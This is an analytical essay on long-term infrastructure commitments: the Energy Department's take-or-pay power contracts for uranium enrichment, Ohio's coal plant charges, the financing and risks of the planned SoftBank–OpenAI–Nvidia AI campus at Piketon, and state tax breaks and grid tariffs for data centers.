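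Under the TVA contract, the department owed a demand charge of 0.94 cents per kilowatt-hour on all the power it reserved, which covered the cost of keeping generating capacity ready. It owed an energy charge of 2.35 cents per kilowatt-hour, for fuel and other running costs, only on the power it took. It therefore saved about 71% of the price of each kilowatt-hour it reserved but did not use.

A buyer pays the demand charge on all the power it reserves, so each unit it takes costs more when it takes less of that power. If d is the demand charge, e the energy charge, K the power reserved and Q the power taken, the effective cost per unit is e + d × K/Q. In fiscal 1983 the department had reserved 3,165 megawatts from TVA and expected to take 1,752, which made its effective cost about 4.0 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 3.3.

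In GAO's *Data on DOE's Uranium Enrichment Power Contracts and the Cost of Power* (1983), the department's plans for fiscal 1983 to 1992 show it leaving about 34% of its contracted TVA power unused, at a cost of $1.23 billion in demand charges. At the time, it was building a plant whose main advantage was saving electricity.

The department had signed the TVA contract when it feared a power shortage. It had run its enrichment plants below capacity since 1972 because TVA couldn't supply enough electricity, according to GAO's *Department of Energy's Uranium Enrichment Activities* (1978). The contract let the department give up 1,000 megawatts a year, but only with eight years' notice. Until the end of fiscal 1981, the department's forecasts showed that it would need all the power, so it first gave notice in fiscal 1982 and the first reduction took effect in fiscal 1990. An overoptimistic forecast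 in the late 1970s could therefore cost money for another decade, even after the mistake was recognized.

The other two suppliers were much more accommodating:

| Supplier | Power originally reserved for fiscal 1983 (megawatts) | Power reserved after renegotiation (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| OVEC | 1,940 | 785 |
| Electric Energy | 735 | 123 |
| TVA | 3,165 | 3,165 |

Their contracts were take-or-pay too, but they released the department because they could sell the power to others. The department estimated that this saved it about half a billion dollars. OVEC's power was also the cheapest of the three, which presumably made buyers easier to find. TVA's rate was 67% higher, and TVA expected to have a surplus until 1995 even without the department's unused share. The department looked for buyers as far away as Louisiana and Florida, but TVA said the contract prohibited resale.

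TVA had a fair case for refusing. It had already paid for generating capacity that the department had asked for, and if the department stopped paying for it, TVA's other customers would have to. Several states now apply the same principle to data centers by requiring them to pay for much of the power capacity they reserve. The demand charges were large in total, but removing them would have lowered the enrichment business's prices by only 4 to 5% in fiscal 1984, according to GAO's *Estimated Effect of Eliminating TVA Electricity Demand Charges* (1983).

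On December 31, 1987, more than two years after the centrifuge cancellation, the department agreed to pay TVA about $1.8 billion through 1994 for power it would not use. The settlement made the department's bill predictable.

### New payers for the old coal plants

Gaseous diffusion at Piketon stopped in 2001. The department had notified OVEC in 2000 that it would end their power contract, which ended on April 30, 2003. Some accounts give the end date as 2005 because the contract, after several extensions, had been due to run through the end of that year.

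Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek were then almost 50 years old and had lost the customer they were built for. The utilities that owned OVEC took over all the output under an agreement among themselves, which they extended in 2011 to June 2040. The agreement works much like a take-or-pay contract, since each company owes its share of the plants' fixed costs whether or not it wants the power. The longer term also helped OVEC borrow for pollution controls, and repaying those loans became another fixed cost.

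This was a new decision rather than one inherited from 1952. Coal power had been cheap for decades, and the owners may have expected it to stay cheap. But cheap natural gas soon pushed down wholesale electricity prices, and the plants often earned less than they cost to run and finance. Ohio's utilities asked state regulators to let them pass the difference on to their customers. In the second half of the 2010s, the regulators approved such charges for AEP Ohio, Duke Energy Ohio and Dayton Power and Light. The utilities described the charges as a hedge, because customers would get a credit whenever the plants made money.

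In 2019 the Ohio legislature passed House Bill 6, which put the charge into law through 2030 and extended it to customers of FirstEnergy, the state's other large electric utility group. Households would pay up to $1.50 a month. The law is better known for its subsidy of about $150 million a year for two nuclear plants owned by a bankrupt subsidiary of FirstEnergy. In July 2020 federal agents arrested Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. Prosecutors said FirstEnergy had secretly channeled about $60 million to a group he controlled, in return for passing the law and protecting it from a referendum. FirstEnergy admitted its part in 2021 and agreed to pay $230 million. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

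The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021 but kept the coal charge for another four years. The main bribery case concerned money from FirstEnergy, which wanted help for its nuclear plants, so the scandal discredited the nuclear subsidy most directly. The coal charge had broader support because it protected several utilities from losses on an agreement that bound them until 2040. A second repeal law, passed in spring 2025, set the charges to zero that August. By then they had reportedly cost Ohio customers $679 million over a decade. That total presumably includes earlier charges that regulators had approved, since House Bill 6's version had been in force for less than six years.

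The second repeal ended the charge, but the agreement still requires the Ohio utilities to pay their shares of the plants' costs. Their shareholders now bear any losses that customers used to cover.

### Why some commitments ended sooner

The centrifuge plant was the easiest commitment to end because it needed a new decision and new money every year. The department owned it outright, and canceling it would cost far less than finishing it. The department also had another technology to promote, so officials could present the cancellation as a change of direction.

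The power contracts required no annual decision, so they continued unless somebody acted. The department needed the supplier's consent to leave early, and got it only where the supplier had another buyer. The difference between OVEC and TVA in 1983 therefore depended more on the resale value of the electricity than on the wording of the contracts. By the 2010s the position had reversed. The market price of OVEC's power was too low, and OVEC's owners looked for customers who would have to buy it.

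The ability to leave also helps explain who paid in the end. Utilities that bought enriched uranium could turn to European or Soviet suppliers, so the department couldn't make them cover the cost of the centrifuge plant. But an Ohio household that switched electricity suppliers still owed the charge for Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek, because the local utility collected it from everyone connected to its wires.

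## The 10-gigawatt AI campus at Piketon

On March 20, 2026, two cabinet secretaries and representatives of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, broke ground on a 10-gigawatt AI campus at the old uranium enrichment site in Piketon. The campus would need about four times as much power as the two coal plants that once served the enrichment operation could produce. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government was using federal land and other assets to ensure that the country "wins the AI race". By early November the developer had cleared land near the first two building sites but had not laid any foundations.

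### What each party has promised

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, plans to build, own and operate the data centers. The company started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and moved into AI infrastructure only in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*. OpenAI will be the tenant, and Nvidia will supply nearly all of the computing equipment. The government's main contribution so far is land. The Department of Energy (2026) says it is leasing part of the site to an SB Energy affiliate, and that SB Energy will pay for a faster cleanup of the old plant. The campus also extends onto private land, as Forster (2026) reported in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*.

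Some of the sums attached to the campus are much firmer than others:

| Commitment | Sum | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants with 9.2 gigawatts of capacity | $33.3 billion of Japanese funding | Announced, but not financed or built |
| Transmission lines and substations | $4.2 billion from SB Energy | Settlement filed on the main line, subject to a grid study |
| OpenAI's leases for about 8 gigawatts of computing | Part of SB Energy's $430 billion backlog | Signed |
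| Nvidia's guarantee | Up to $105 billion | Signed, but not yet in effect |
| Nvidia's purchase of SB Energy shares | $3 billion | Half paid, half due when SB Energy goes public |
| Payments to schools and local governments in place of property tax | Up to $1.5 billion | Draft terms |

Much of the status column comes from *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which analyzes the documents SB Energy filed for its planned stock market listing. The largest payments that have clearly been made were for shares in SB Energy: $1.5 billion from Nvidia and, earlier in the year, $500 million each from OpenAI and SoftBank. SB Energy also has projects in Texas, so not all of this money will go to Ohio. In August the financing of the campus itself was still undecided, according to sources in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, Reuters), who expected a mix of equity,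 project loans and perhaps bonds. Some of the equity may come from the listing, which SB Energy has considered postponing until 2027, according to *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* (The Information).

The $33.3 billion for gas plants is the least certain of the large sums. American officials present it as part of a trade deal in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. The Commerce Department and an arm of Japan's state-owned export lender would jointly own the plants through an investment vehicle, and a SoftBank affiliate would run them. But SB Energy told investors that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between it and any government body to fund or build them. State hearings on the first plant, which would produce 1.77 gigawatts, begin on December 10. In mid-November, a 5-gigawatt plant was still at the pre-application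 stage, and nobody had applied to build the pipeline.

Reports also differ on how long OpenAI has committed to stay. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave the lease as 10 years, but the joint announcement published by Nvidia (2026) and the company's filings, which are better evidence, give it as 20. A 10-year lease would let OpenAI leave in 2038 without breaking any commitment.

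### The campus and Stargate

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank's 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* noted in spring 2026 that nobody had formally named Piketon as part of Stargate. The lack of a formal designation now makes little practical difference, because OpenAI has since become the tenant and SB Energy is already a Stargate partner through a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas.

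Stargate is a collection of projects with different owners and lenders, so it is hard to say how much of the $500 billion has been spent. The first buildings at the original campus in Abilene, Texas, began operating in 2025. The Milam County campus was under construction in September 2026, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). SB Energy expected its first data center revenue to come from another Texas campus, built for SoftBank, with an initial phase of about 50 megawatts. Piketon would add 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, none of which has been built.

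### How Nvidia's guarantee works

OpenAI doesn't have an investment-grade credit rating, so lenders are reluctant to finance buildings backed only by its rent payments. Nvidia's guarantee lets them rely on Nvidia's credit instead, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*.

In July, Nvidia was reportedly considering a guarantee of about $250 billion, and its shares fell 4.5% in a morning (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026). By the time it signed in August, it had cut the maximum to $105 billion. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) thought the risk had been making investors very nervous. But the smaller guarantee covers only about half of the campus, so the amount guaranteed per gigawatt of computing capacity fell by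 only about a fifth, from about $31 billion to $25 billion.

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) describes the terms that Nvidia disclosed. Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or fails to pay its rent. The owner of the building then looks for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia covers any shortfall between what the owner recovers and the guaranteed minimum value, up to the cap. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but it would owe that money when it had already failed to pay its rent.

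R is likely to be low if OpenAI defaults, because whatever ruined OpenAI would probably hurt other AI companies as well. Suppose G is $80 billion at the time of the default. In a strong market, the owner recovers 90% of that and Nvidia pays $8 billion. In a weak market, the owner recovers 30% and Nvidia pays $56 billion. If the two markets were equally likely, the expected payment would be $32 billion. If there were an 80% chance that a default came in a weak market, it would be about $46 billion.

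Nvidia could afford to pay even the maximum under its guarantee. Its quarterly report gives a net income of $118 billion for the six months to July (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment for the campus's first 4.25 gigawatts could bring in $150–200 billion. At the company's latest gross margin of 75%, that is $112–150 billion in gross profit, which would more than cover the whole guarantee, provided that Nvidia had already sold one full generation of chips and been paid for it. In July it was reportedly also discussing up to $350 billion of financing for chips. If it lends to its own customer, it could lose money on both the loans and the guarantee.

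Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia is supporting a customer so that the customer can buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replies that OpenAI will pay the rent. It will if all goes well, but Nvidia's willingness to sign is weak evidence that the campus would be a good investment for anyone who doesn't sell chips.

### The first nine buildings and the other eight

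OpenAI signed 17 leases in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, and the plans allow for up to 17 buildings. That averages about 470 megawatts of computing capacity per building. Nvidia's guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases, almost exactly the capacity of nine buildings. SB Energy hopes to open the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the last phase in 2032.

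Nvidia has an option to provide credit support for the remaining 3.8 gigawatts. OpenAI has already leased that capacity, but SB Energy can terminate leases if the required credit support is late. If Nvidia declines, the later buildings will probably need another guarantor or a better credit rating for OpenAI. OpenAI can also terminate leases over missed milestones. A delay to the gas plants could stop the later phases even if OpenAI still wanted them, because 8 gigawatts of computing needs about 10 gigawatts of generation.

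The campus could end up with two, nine or 17 buildings, depending on conditions related to credit, power and construction. None of these conditions depends on whether the race argument still holds, except indirectly, because lenders and Nvidia will consider the demand for AI before committing to more.

### How long each part lasts

The parts of the campus would wear out at very different times. The table below shows the length of OpenAI's lease and rough industry norms for the other figures. Well-maintained assets can last much longer, as the 70-year-old coal plants have.

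| Part | Typical life | End date if it starts in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3–6 years | 2031–2034 |
| OpenAI's lease | 20 years | 2048 |
| Data center buildings | 20–40 years | 2048–2068 |
| Gas plants | 30–40 years | 2058–2068 |
| Transmission lines | 50 years or more | 2078 or later |

The chips are the most expensive part of the campus and the first that would need replacing. By about 2034, someone would have to decide whether to spend another $150–200 billion on equipment for the first nine buildings. That decision point makes an AI campus easier to abandon than a canal or a railway, which requires most of its spending at the start. Nvidia presents the replacement cycle as an advantage, because one site can host several generations of its products.

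The buildings and power supply would still be there when the first chips wore out, so staying would be easier to justify than building the campus had been. The power plants would outlast the lease by at least ten years, much as the coal plants outlasted the government's need for enriched uranium.

### Who pays if OpenAI leaves

The answer depends on when OpenAI leaves and how:

| What happens | Who bears most of the loss |
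|---|---|
| OpenAI fails before a building opens | SB Energy, its shareholders and its construction lenders |
| OpenAI stays solvent but leaves a finished building half empty | OpenAI, which still owes the rent |
| OpenAI stops paying after ten years | Nvidia, for the guaranteed part of any shortfall |
| OpenAI uses a right in its lease to leave | SB Energy and its lenders |
| OpenAI earns a good credit rating and fails later | SB Energy and its lenders |

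Nvidia's guarantee on each building generally starts only when the lease does, so it offers little protection during construction. It also ends if OpenAI terminates a lease as its terms allow or gets a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI could later lose that rating, so lenders could need the guarantee in 2038, years after it had ended.

If OpenAI stopped paying in the tenth year, Nvidia's exposure would be smaller than it is today because the guarantee shrinks over each lease. If it shrank in equal steps, the maximum for the nine buildings would be about $52 billion halfway through the leases, but Nvidia's August disclosure didn't include the actual schedule. The guarantee doesn't cover the chips, so whoever owned or had financed them would have to find another use for them or take the loss.

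Electricity is the part most likely to affect the public. The Energy Department says the project will pay for new power plants and lines whether or not it uses the power, as in the take-or-pay enrichment contracts. That protects Ohio households only while the companies behind the project can pay. The gas plants are a more direct public risk because the Commerce Department would be a part owner. If the campus failed, the owners would have to sell the power to other customers, and the two governments' losses would depend on the price.

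### Talk of a government backstop

A backstop is a government promise to cover losses if a borrower can't pay. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal backstop could help pay for AI infrastructure, then quickly withdrew the word. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had several leading AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

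The race argument supports a backstop. If being first is worth far more to the country than to any single company, private lenders will finance too little, and a guarantee would lower borrowing costs without immediate spending. But a guarantee makes lenders less careful and leaves taxpayers with the losses while shareholders keep the gains. It also postpones the cost until the borrower is failing, when the government has the fewest choices.

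At Piketon, a private company has provided the support that a federal backstop would. SB Energy anticipates no federal financing for the data centers, according to its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a federal permit document. I think the greater risk is that the government will rescue the project without having promised to. Sacks's reasoning works if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but it is weaker if demand for AI falls short everywhere, because the other companies would then be unable to take over 8 gigawatts in Ohio. A statement from 2025 also would not bind officials dealing with a half-finished campus in 2031.

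### Reuse and China's idle data centers

Nvidia says that if OpenAI leaves, somebody else could rent the capacity, because other companies use the same chips and software. State of AI objects that no purpose-built campus of this size has come back on the market, and that Nvidia would need a tenant willing to take 4.25 gigawatts in rural Ohio. The second point is probably too pessimistic, because each building has its own lease and the owner could look for several tenants. Demand is also strong at present. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Elon Musk wrote in November that rental prices were rising for large blocks of computing power and falling for small amounts.

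Reuse can fail even when a country wants more AI, as it did in China. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese local governments, state-owned firms and private investors announced hundreds of AI data centers. They put many in remote provinces with cheap land and electricity, and intended them mainly for training new models. Training can take place far from users, but it needs large groups of chips working closely together. Demand then moved toward inference, or running finished models for customers. After DeepSeek released strong open models, many Chinese companies saw less reason to train their own.

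By early 2025, Chinese media were reporting that as much as 80% of the newly built data center capacity stood idle. That figure is hard to check, but the problem was real enough for officials to look for ways to pool and resell the surplus. Much of the capacity was poorly suited to inference, which needs fast connections to users and often different equipment, and some owners had little experience with AI. The capacity went unused even though China was short of advanced chips and badly wanted computing power.

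Piketon has some protection against this. Its developer signed a tenant before building, southern Ohio is fairly close to the big eastern cities, and each new generation of chips would give the owner a chance to adapt the site to new uses. A shift from training to inference would probably not be enough to empty it. The site would be in more trouble if AI companies learned to do the same work with much less computing power and customers didn't respond by using more AI, because then every possible replacement tenant would have spare capacity too.

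### Would it be hard to stop?

The prospect of jobs and local revenue already gives people a reason to support the campus. OpenAI predicts 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 permanent jobs. In March, the Energy Department gave figures of more than 10,000 construction jobs and 2,000 permanent ones. Under draft terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment, schools, townships and other local bodies would receive up to $1.5 billion in place of property tax. SB Energy would owe $120 million of that even if no building ever operated. The rest would come from payments of about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years, so the schools would have a reason to support each additional building.

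The Energy Department also has a stake in the campus, because SB Energy's money will help it clean up the enrichment plant. Tim Walsh, the official in charge of the cleanup, promoted the campus in Cincinnati in October, as Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. Walsh may be right about the project's merits, but his department's stake makes it a poor judge of whether the project should continue.

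The companies also have financial ties to one another. OpenAI and Nvidia have both invested in SB Energy, and OpenAI holds warrants, which are rights to buy more shares. Some of the warrants depend on SB Energy reaching set market values. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia might prefer lending it more to paying out on the guarantee. Each loan could be sensible on its own and still add to the eventual loss, as with the owner who kept finding that $7 billion remained to be spent.

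Japan's role makes the gas plants harder to abandon, but less so than it appears. SB Energy has no agreement with the American or Japanese government that would oblige anyone to finish them, whereas the Concorde treaty bound Britain and France to finish an aircraft. Withdrawing could still reopen a trade bargain, which would be awkward for both Washington and Tokyo.

Private investors have already changed the project, which is the strongest evidence against lock-in. After they objected to a $250 billion guarantee, Nvidia signed a smaller one that left half of the campus for later. Clinch River's supporters in Congress faced no comparable pressure, because they weren't risking their own money. If the campus failed, the companies' shareholders and lenders would bear most of the loss on the data centers, which is a good reason for the government to leave the decision to them.

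Making the campus easier to cancel would also have drawbacks. Lenders want a long lease and a guarantee because they can't recover the cost of a building in a few years. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt data center costs $543 million. Scaled up to 8 gigawatts, that would be about $43 billion, not counting anything the country might lose if the race is real.

For now, stopping would still be fairly cheap relative to the size of the project. C, the cost left to pay, is still almost the whole cost, and there is little on the site to salvage or dismantle. That will change one building at a time as construction loans close and contractors start work. The draft county terms include separate payments of $100 million due after the financing closes for the first, third and fifth buildings. Officials who have doubts about the gas plants or the land lease will have the most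 influence before the first loan closes, well before any computers arrive.

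## State tax exemptions and grid costs for data centers

The Piketon campus will depend mostly on private credit, but many other data centers get public help that no legislature has to renew each year. States waive sales tax on the centers' equipment, and utilities build them power lines that other customers may end up paying for. In November 2026, voters rejected new data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them directly. So far, the backlash has restricted new projects more than it has taken benefits away from existing ones.

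### Virginia's open-ended tax break

Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, but the state's tax break began as help for one struggling rural county. In 2008 a legislator wanted to bring an employer to Mecklenburg County, and the state agreed to waive sales tax on equipment for a data center there. Microsoft chose the county in 2010. Cardinal News (2026) recounts that Virginia's leaders were stung when Apple picked North Carolina for a $1 billion data center in 2009. The next year they extended the exemption to the whole state to compete with North Carolina.

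To qualify, a company must generally invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. It can use the exemption immediately, but it has to repay the money if it misses its targets, usually after three years. This clawback protects the state only in those early years. A company that has met the targets pays no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or generators until the exemption expires, and this includes the replacement servers it buys about every five years.

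The exemption was due to end in 2020, but in 2016 the legislature extended it to 2035. A 2023 law carrying out a deal with Amazon Web Services allows a longer extension. According to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*, the exemption can last until 2040 in return for $35 billion of investment and 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 for $100 billion and 2,500 jobs.

The cost grew far beyond what legislators had expected:

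| Figure | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate in 2008, for the first bill | Up to $1.54 million |
| Estimate in 2010, for fiscal 2012 | $2.8 million |
| Estimate in 2016, for fiscal 2021 | $56.6 million |
| Later estimate for fiscal 2015 | $93 million |
| Companies' reports for fiscal 2023 | $929 million |
| Companies' reports for fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion |

The last two figures include local and regional sales taxes, which made up about a quarter of the total in 2023. The officials who prepared the 2010 estimate warned that it covered only one project and that the cost in later years was unknown. The 2016 estimate, from The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group, is harder to excuse because, by a later calculation, the exemption had already cost more in 2015 than officials expected it to cost in 2021. The legislature extended the exemption to 2035 in 2016 but did not require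 every company to report its savings until 2021.

Defenders of the sales tax exemption say it isn't really a subsidy. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment such as factory machinery, so taxing servers would be the distortion. That is a reasonable view of how sales tax should work, but Virginia treats this exemption as an incentive, granting it only to companies that sign an agreement and promise jobs and investment. The exemption accounted for 53% of Virginia's spending on business incentives from fiscal 2015 to 2024, according to JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*.

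### How much would have come anyway?

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), attributes 74,000 jobs in the state to the industry, but 59,000 of them come from the construction phase. A typical data center has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. Virginia can therefore keep most of those jobs only if construction continues. JLARC also found that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar of tax it gives up on data centers, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive.

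These numbers depend on how many data centers the exemption attracted. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) estimated that the exemption was responsible for "up to 90 percent" of the activity at the data centers using it. JLARC calculated that the tax savings equaled 21% of those data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then used a general scale to convert those savings into an effect on business decisions. It warned that the method left out other reasons for choosing a site, and Virginia has several, including an excellent fiber network and the federal government as a nearby customer.

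The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) dropped the "up to" and used 90% as its estimate of the share of construction due to the exemption. University of Georgia researchers also used the 90% figure in a 2022 study of their own state's exemption. Three years later, after comparing records on 34 Georgia data centers with a national database, they estimated 30% instead, meaning that 70% of the construction would have happened anyway (Justice and Shepherd 2025, *Tax Incentive Evaluation*).

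This difference determines whether Virginia's exemption makes or loses money for the state. The tax department expects investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, against $3.23 billion in waived sales tax, for a net gain of $2.11 billion. If a share *s* of the investment would have come without the exemption, Virginia would have collected both kinds of tax on that share, or *s* × $8.58 billion. That amount equals the net gain when *s* is about 25%, so the exemption pays for itself only if it attracted at least three-quarters of the investment. Virginia is $1.25 billion better off if the exemption attracted 90% of the investment, as the department assumes, but $3.9 billion worse off if it attracted 30%, as in Georgia.

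Georgia's figure may not apply to Virginia, whose natural advantages suggest that even more of its data centers would have come without an exemption. But California and New Jersey offer no exemption and have surprisingly small data center markets for places so close to Silicon Valley and Wall Street. Companies can choose among 34 states with exemptions, so a state that ends its exemption alone may lose projects even if exemptions do little to increase construction nationwide.

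### Trying to take it back

In early 2026 the Virginia Senate proposed ending the exemption in January 2027, eight years early. Some senators behind the proposal had voted for the Amazon law three years before. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the change would "effectively halt investment" (Inside Climate News, *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*). Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats also objected, arguing that repeal would amount to breaking a contract (E&E News, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). When the Senate later proposed a fee on data centers instead, a construction union that wanted the exemption extended was disappointed, and workers packed the hearing room (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*).

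The dispute held up the state budget until June, when legislators kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use. News From The States reports that the state will refund any revenue from the tax above $600 million a year. Data centers would reach that cap at a constant load of about 6,200 megawatts, not far above the roughly 5,050 megawatts they used in 2024. The new tax recovers almost a third of what the exemption cost in 2025, but growth beyond the cap will increase the cost of the exemption without raising more tax revenue.

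Ohio's governor had paused the state's exemption by July 2026, according to the National Taxpayers Union. It is too early to know how this affected investment, because a data center takes about two years from approval to opening. Ohio had also changed its electricity rules a year earlier, which could explain any fall in new projects as well as the pause could. OpenAI still signed its Piketon leases in August, but the developer had broken ground in March, so the leases are weak evidence about companies that had yet to choose a state. Georgia's governor vetoed a 2024 bill to pause new exemptions there.

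### Who pays for power lines nobody uses

A utility recovers the cost of its power lines through rates approved by regulators. If it builds lines for a large customer who never arrives, it still has to pay for them, and its other customers may have to cover the cost.

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on lines and substations for 1,000 megawatts of new data centers. Repaying and maintaining them costs $200 million a year for 30 years. The data centers sign up for the full amount but use only 400 megawatts, and the utility's one million households cover whatever the data centers don't pay:

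| What data centers must pay for | Their annual payment | Left for households | Added to each monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the capacity they use | $80 million | $120 million | $10.00 |
| At least 65% of what they reserved | $130 million | $70 million | $5.83 |
| At least 85% of what they reserved | $170 million | $30 million | $2.50 |

In 2024, AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, had requests for more than 30,000 megawatts of new data centers in central Ohio, while Columbus and its suburbs use about 4,000 megawatts at their peak, according to OK Energy Today's *PSO parent’s proposal focuses on financial risk of power-hungry data centers* (2024). The company stopped signing new agreements there and asked regulators for stricter terms. In July 2025, the regulators approved a tariff, or set of prices and conditions, for new data centers above 25 megawatts.

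Under the tariff, a data center pays for up to 85% of the capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses it. According to the law firm Vorys, the contract gives the data center up to four years to reach full load and then runs for at least eight more. A company without a strong credit rating and plenty of cash must also put up collateral. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that the collateral is half of the minimum charges.

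A company can leave early by paying three years of minimum charges, but only after five years at full load, according to Power Magazine. With the longest build-up period and the shortest contract, the earliest exit is at the end of year nine of 12, so the fee equals what the company would owe if it stayed for the remaining three years and used no power. This is a take-or-pay contract, similar to the one under which the Energy Department had to pay the Tennessee Valley Authority for power it didn't use.

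The protection still ends long before the power lines wear out. If the data centers in the example left after nine years, they would pay an exit fee of $510 million. The lines would still have $4.2 billion in costs left over the next 21 years, and households could have to pay whatever the fee didn't cover unless the utility found new customers. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't generate it, so the tariff also can't stop data centers from pushing up the price of power itself.

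The larger problem could be that the data centers do arrive and everyone has to compete for scarce power. A minimum payment protects other customers if the demand doesn't arrive, but it does much less for them in this case. The Virginia auditors found that data centers there were paying their full share of current costs, but expected the power plants and lines needed for future data centers to add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

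### From 30,000 megawatts to 5,700

Once the tariff applied, AEP Ohio cut its projection of new demand from 30,000 megawatts to about 5,700. The company presents this as a success. Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the first number was inflated all along and AEP is only now admitting it. Both may be right. When developers could hold a place in the queue for little money, they had good reason to apply in several places at once. The tariff required them to pay for a study and commit to a contract, which many evidently didn't want to do.

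The drop might also include real projects that went elsewhere. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff could drive investment to other states. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the tariff and proposed an alternative that would have moved more of the cost onto households, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) by Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers. AEP Ohio's totals don't show how much of the drop came from lost projects and how much from proposals that were never serious. But the remaining demand is more than half of the 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts that all the utility's customers together have used at their peak in recent years, so the tariff has not driven the industry out.

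If the old projection had gone unchallenged, AEP Ohio could have built grid infrastructure for data centers that nobody intended to open. Virginia may have a similar problem, since Dominion, its largest utility, had 70,000 megawatts of large power requests pending at the end of 2025.

### Who defends data centers and who opposes them

Local governments have the strongest reason to defend existing data centers. The Virginia tax department estimates that about two-thirds of the tax revenue from data centers goes to localities, mostly through property taxes, while the state bore roughly three-quarters of the exemption's cost in 2023. Data centers supply 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, the center of the industry. In Mecklenburg County, they fund about a quarter of the budget and helped pay for a new high school. Other rural counties that are only starting to attract data centers may resent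 richer areas for ending the tax break now.

Builders and unions need new construction more than they need finished data centers. Utilities earn a return on new lines but also want protection in case a data center customer leaves.

*Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers joining environmental groups to oppose data centers over water, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, one such group has challenged the well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. Higher electricity bills have also given people who live far from data centers a reason to object. A Gallup poll cited in Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* found that 71% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their own community. President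 Trump has continued to defend data centers, saying the jobs and taxes are "just enormous".

### The November 2026 elections

Towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They approved 40 of them (Arria, 2026, *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*). In Ohio, ten cities and villages voted on charter amendments against very large data centers, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Some of the Ohio measures blocked a project a developer had already proposed, while others were precautions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). These results probably overstate national opposition, because towns where opponents have already organized are more likely to hold such votes.

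Candidates also campaigned on the issue. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers. Of the 34 winners in governor's races that had been called, 32 supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. One of them, Wisconsin Democrat David Crowley, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want to pause construction. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue.

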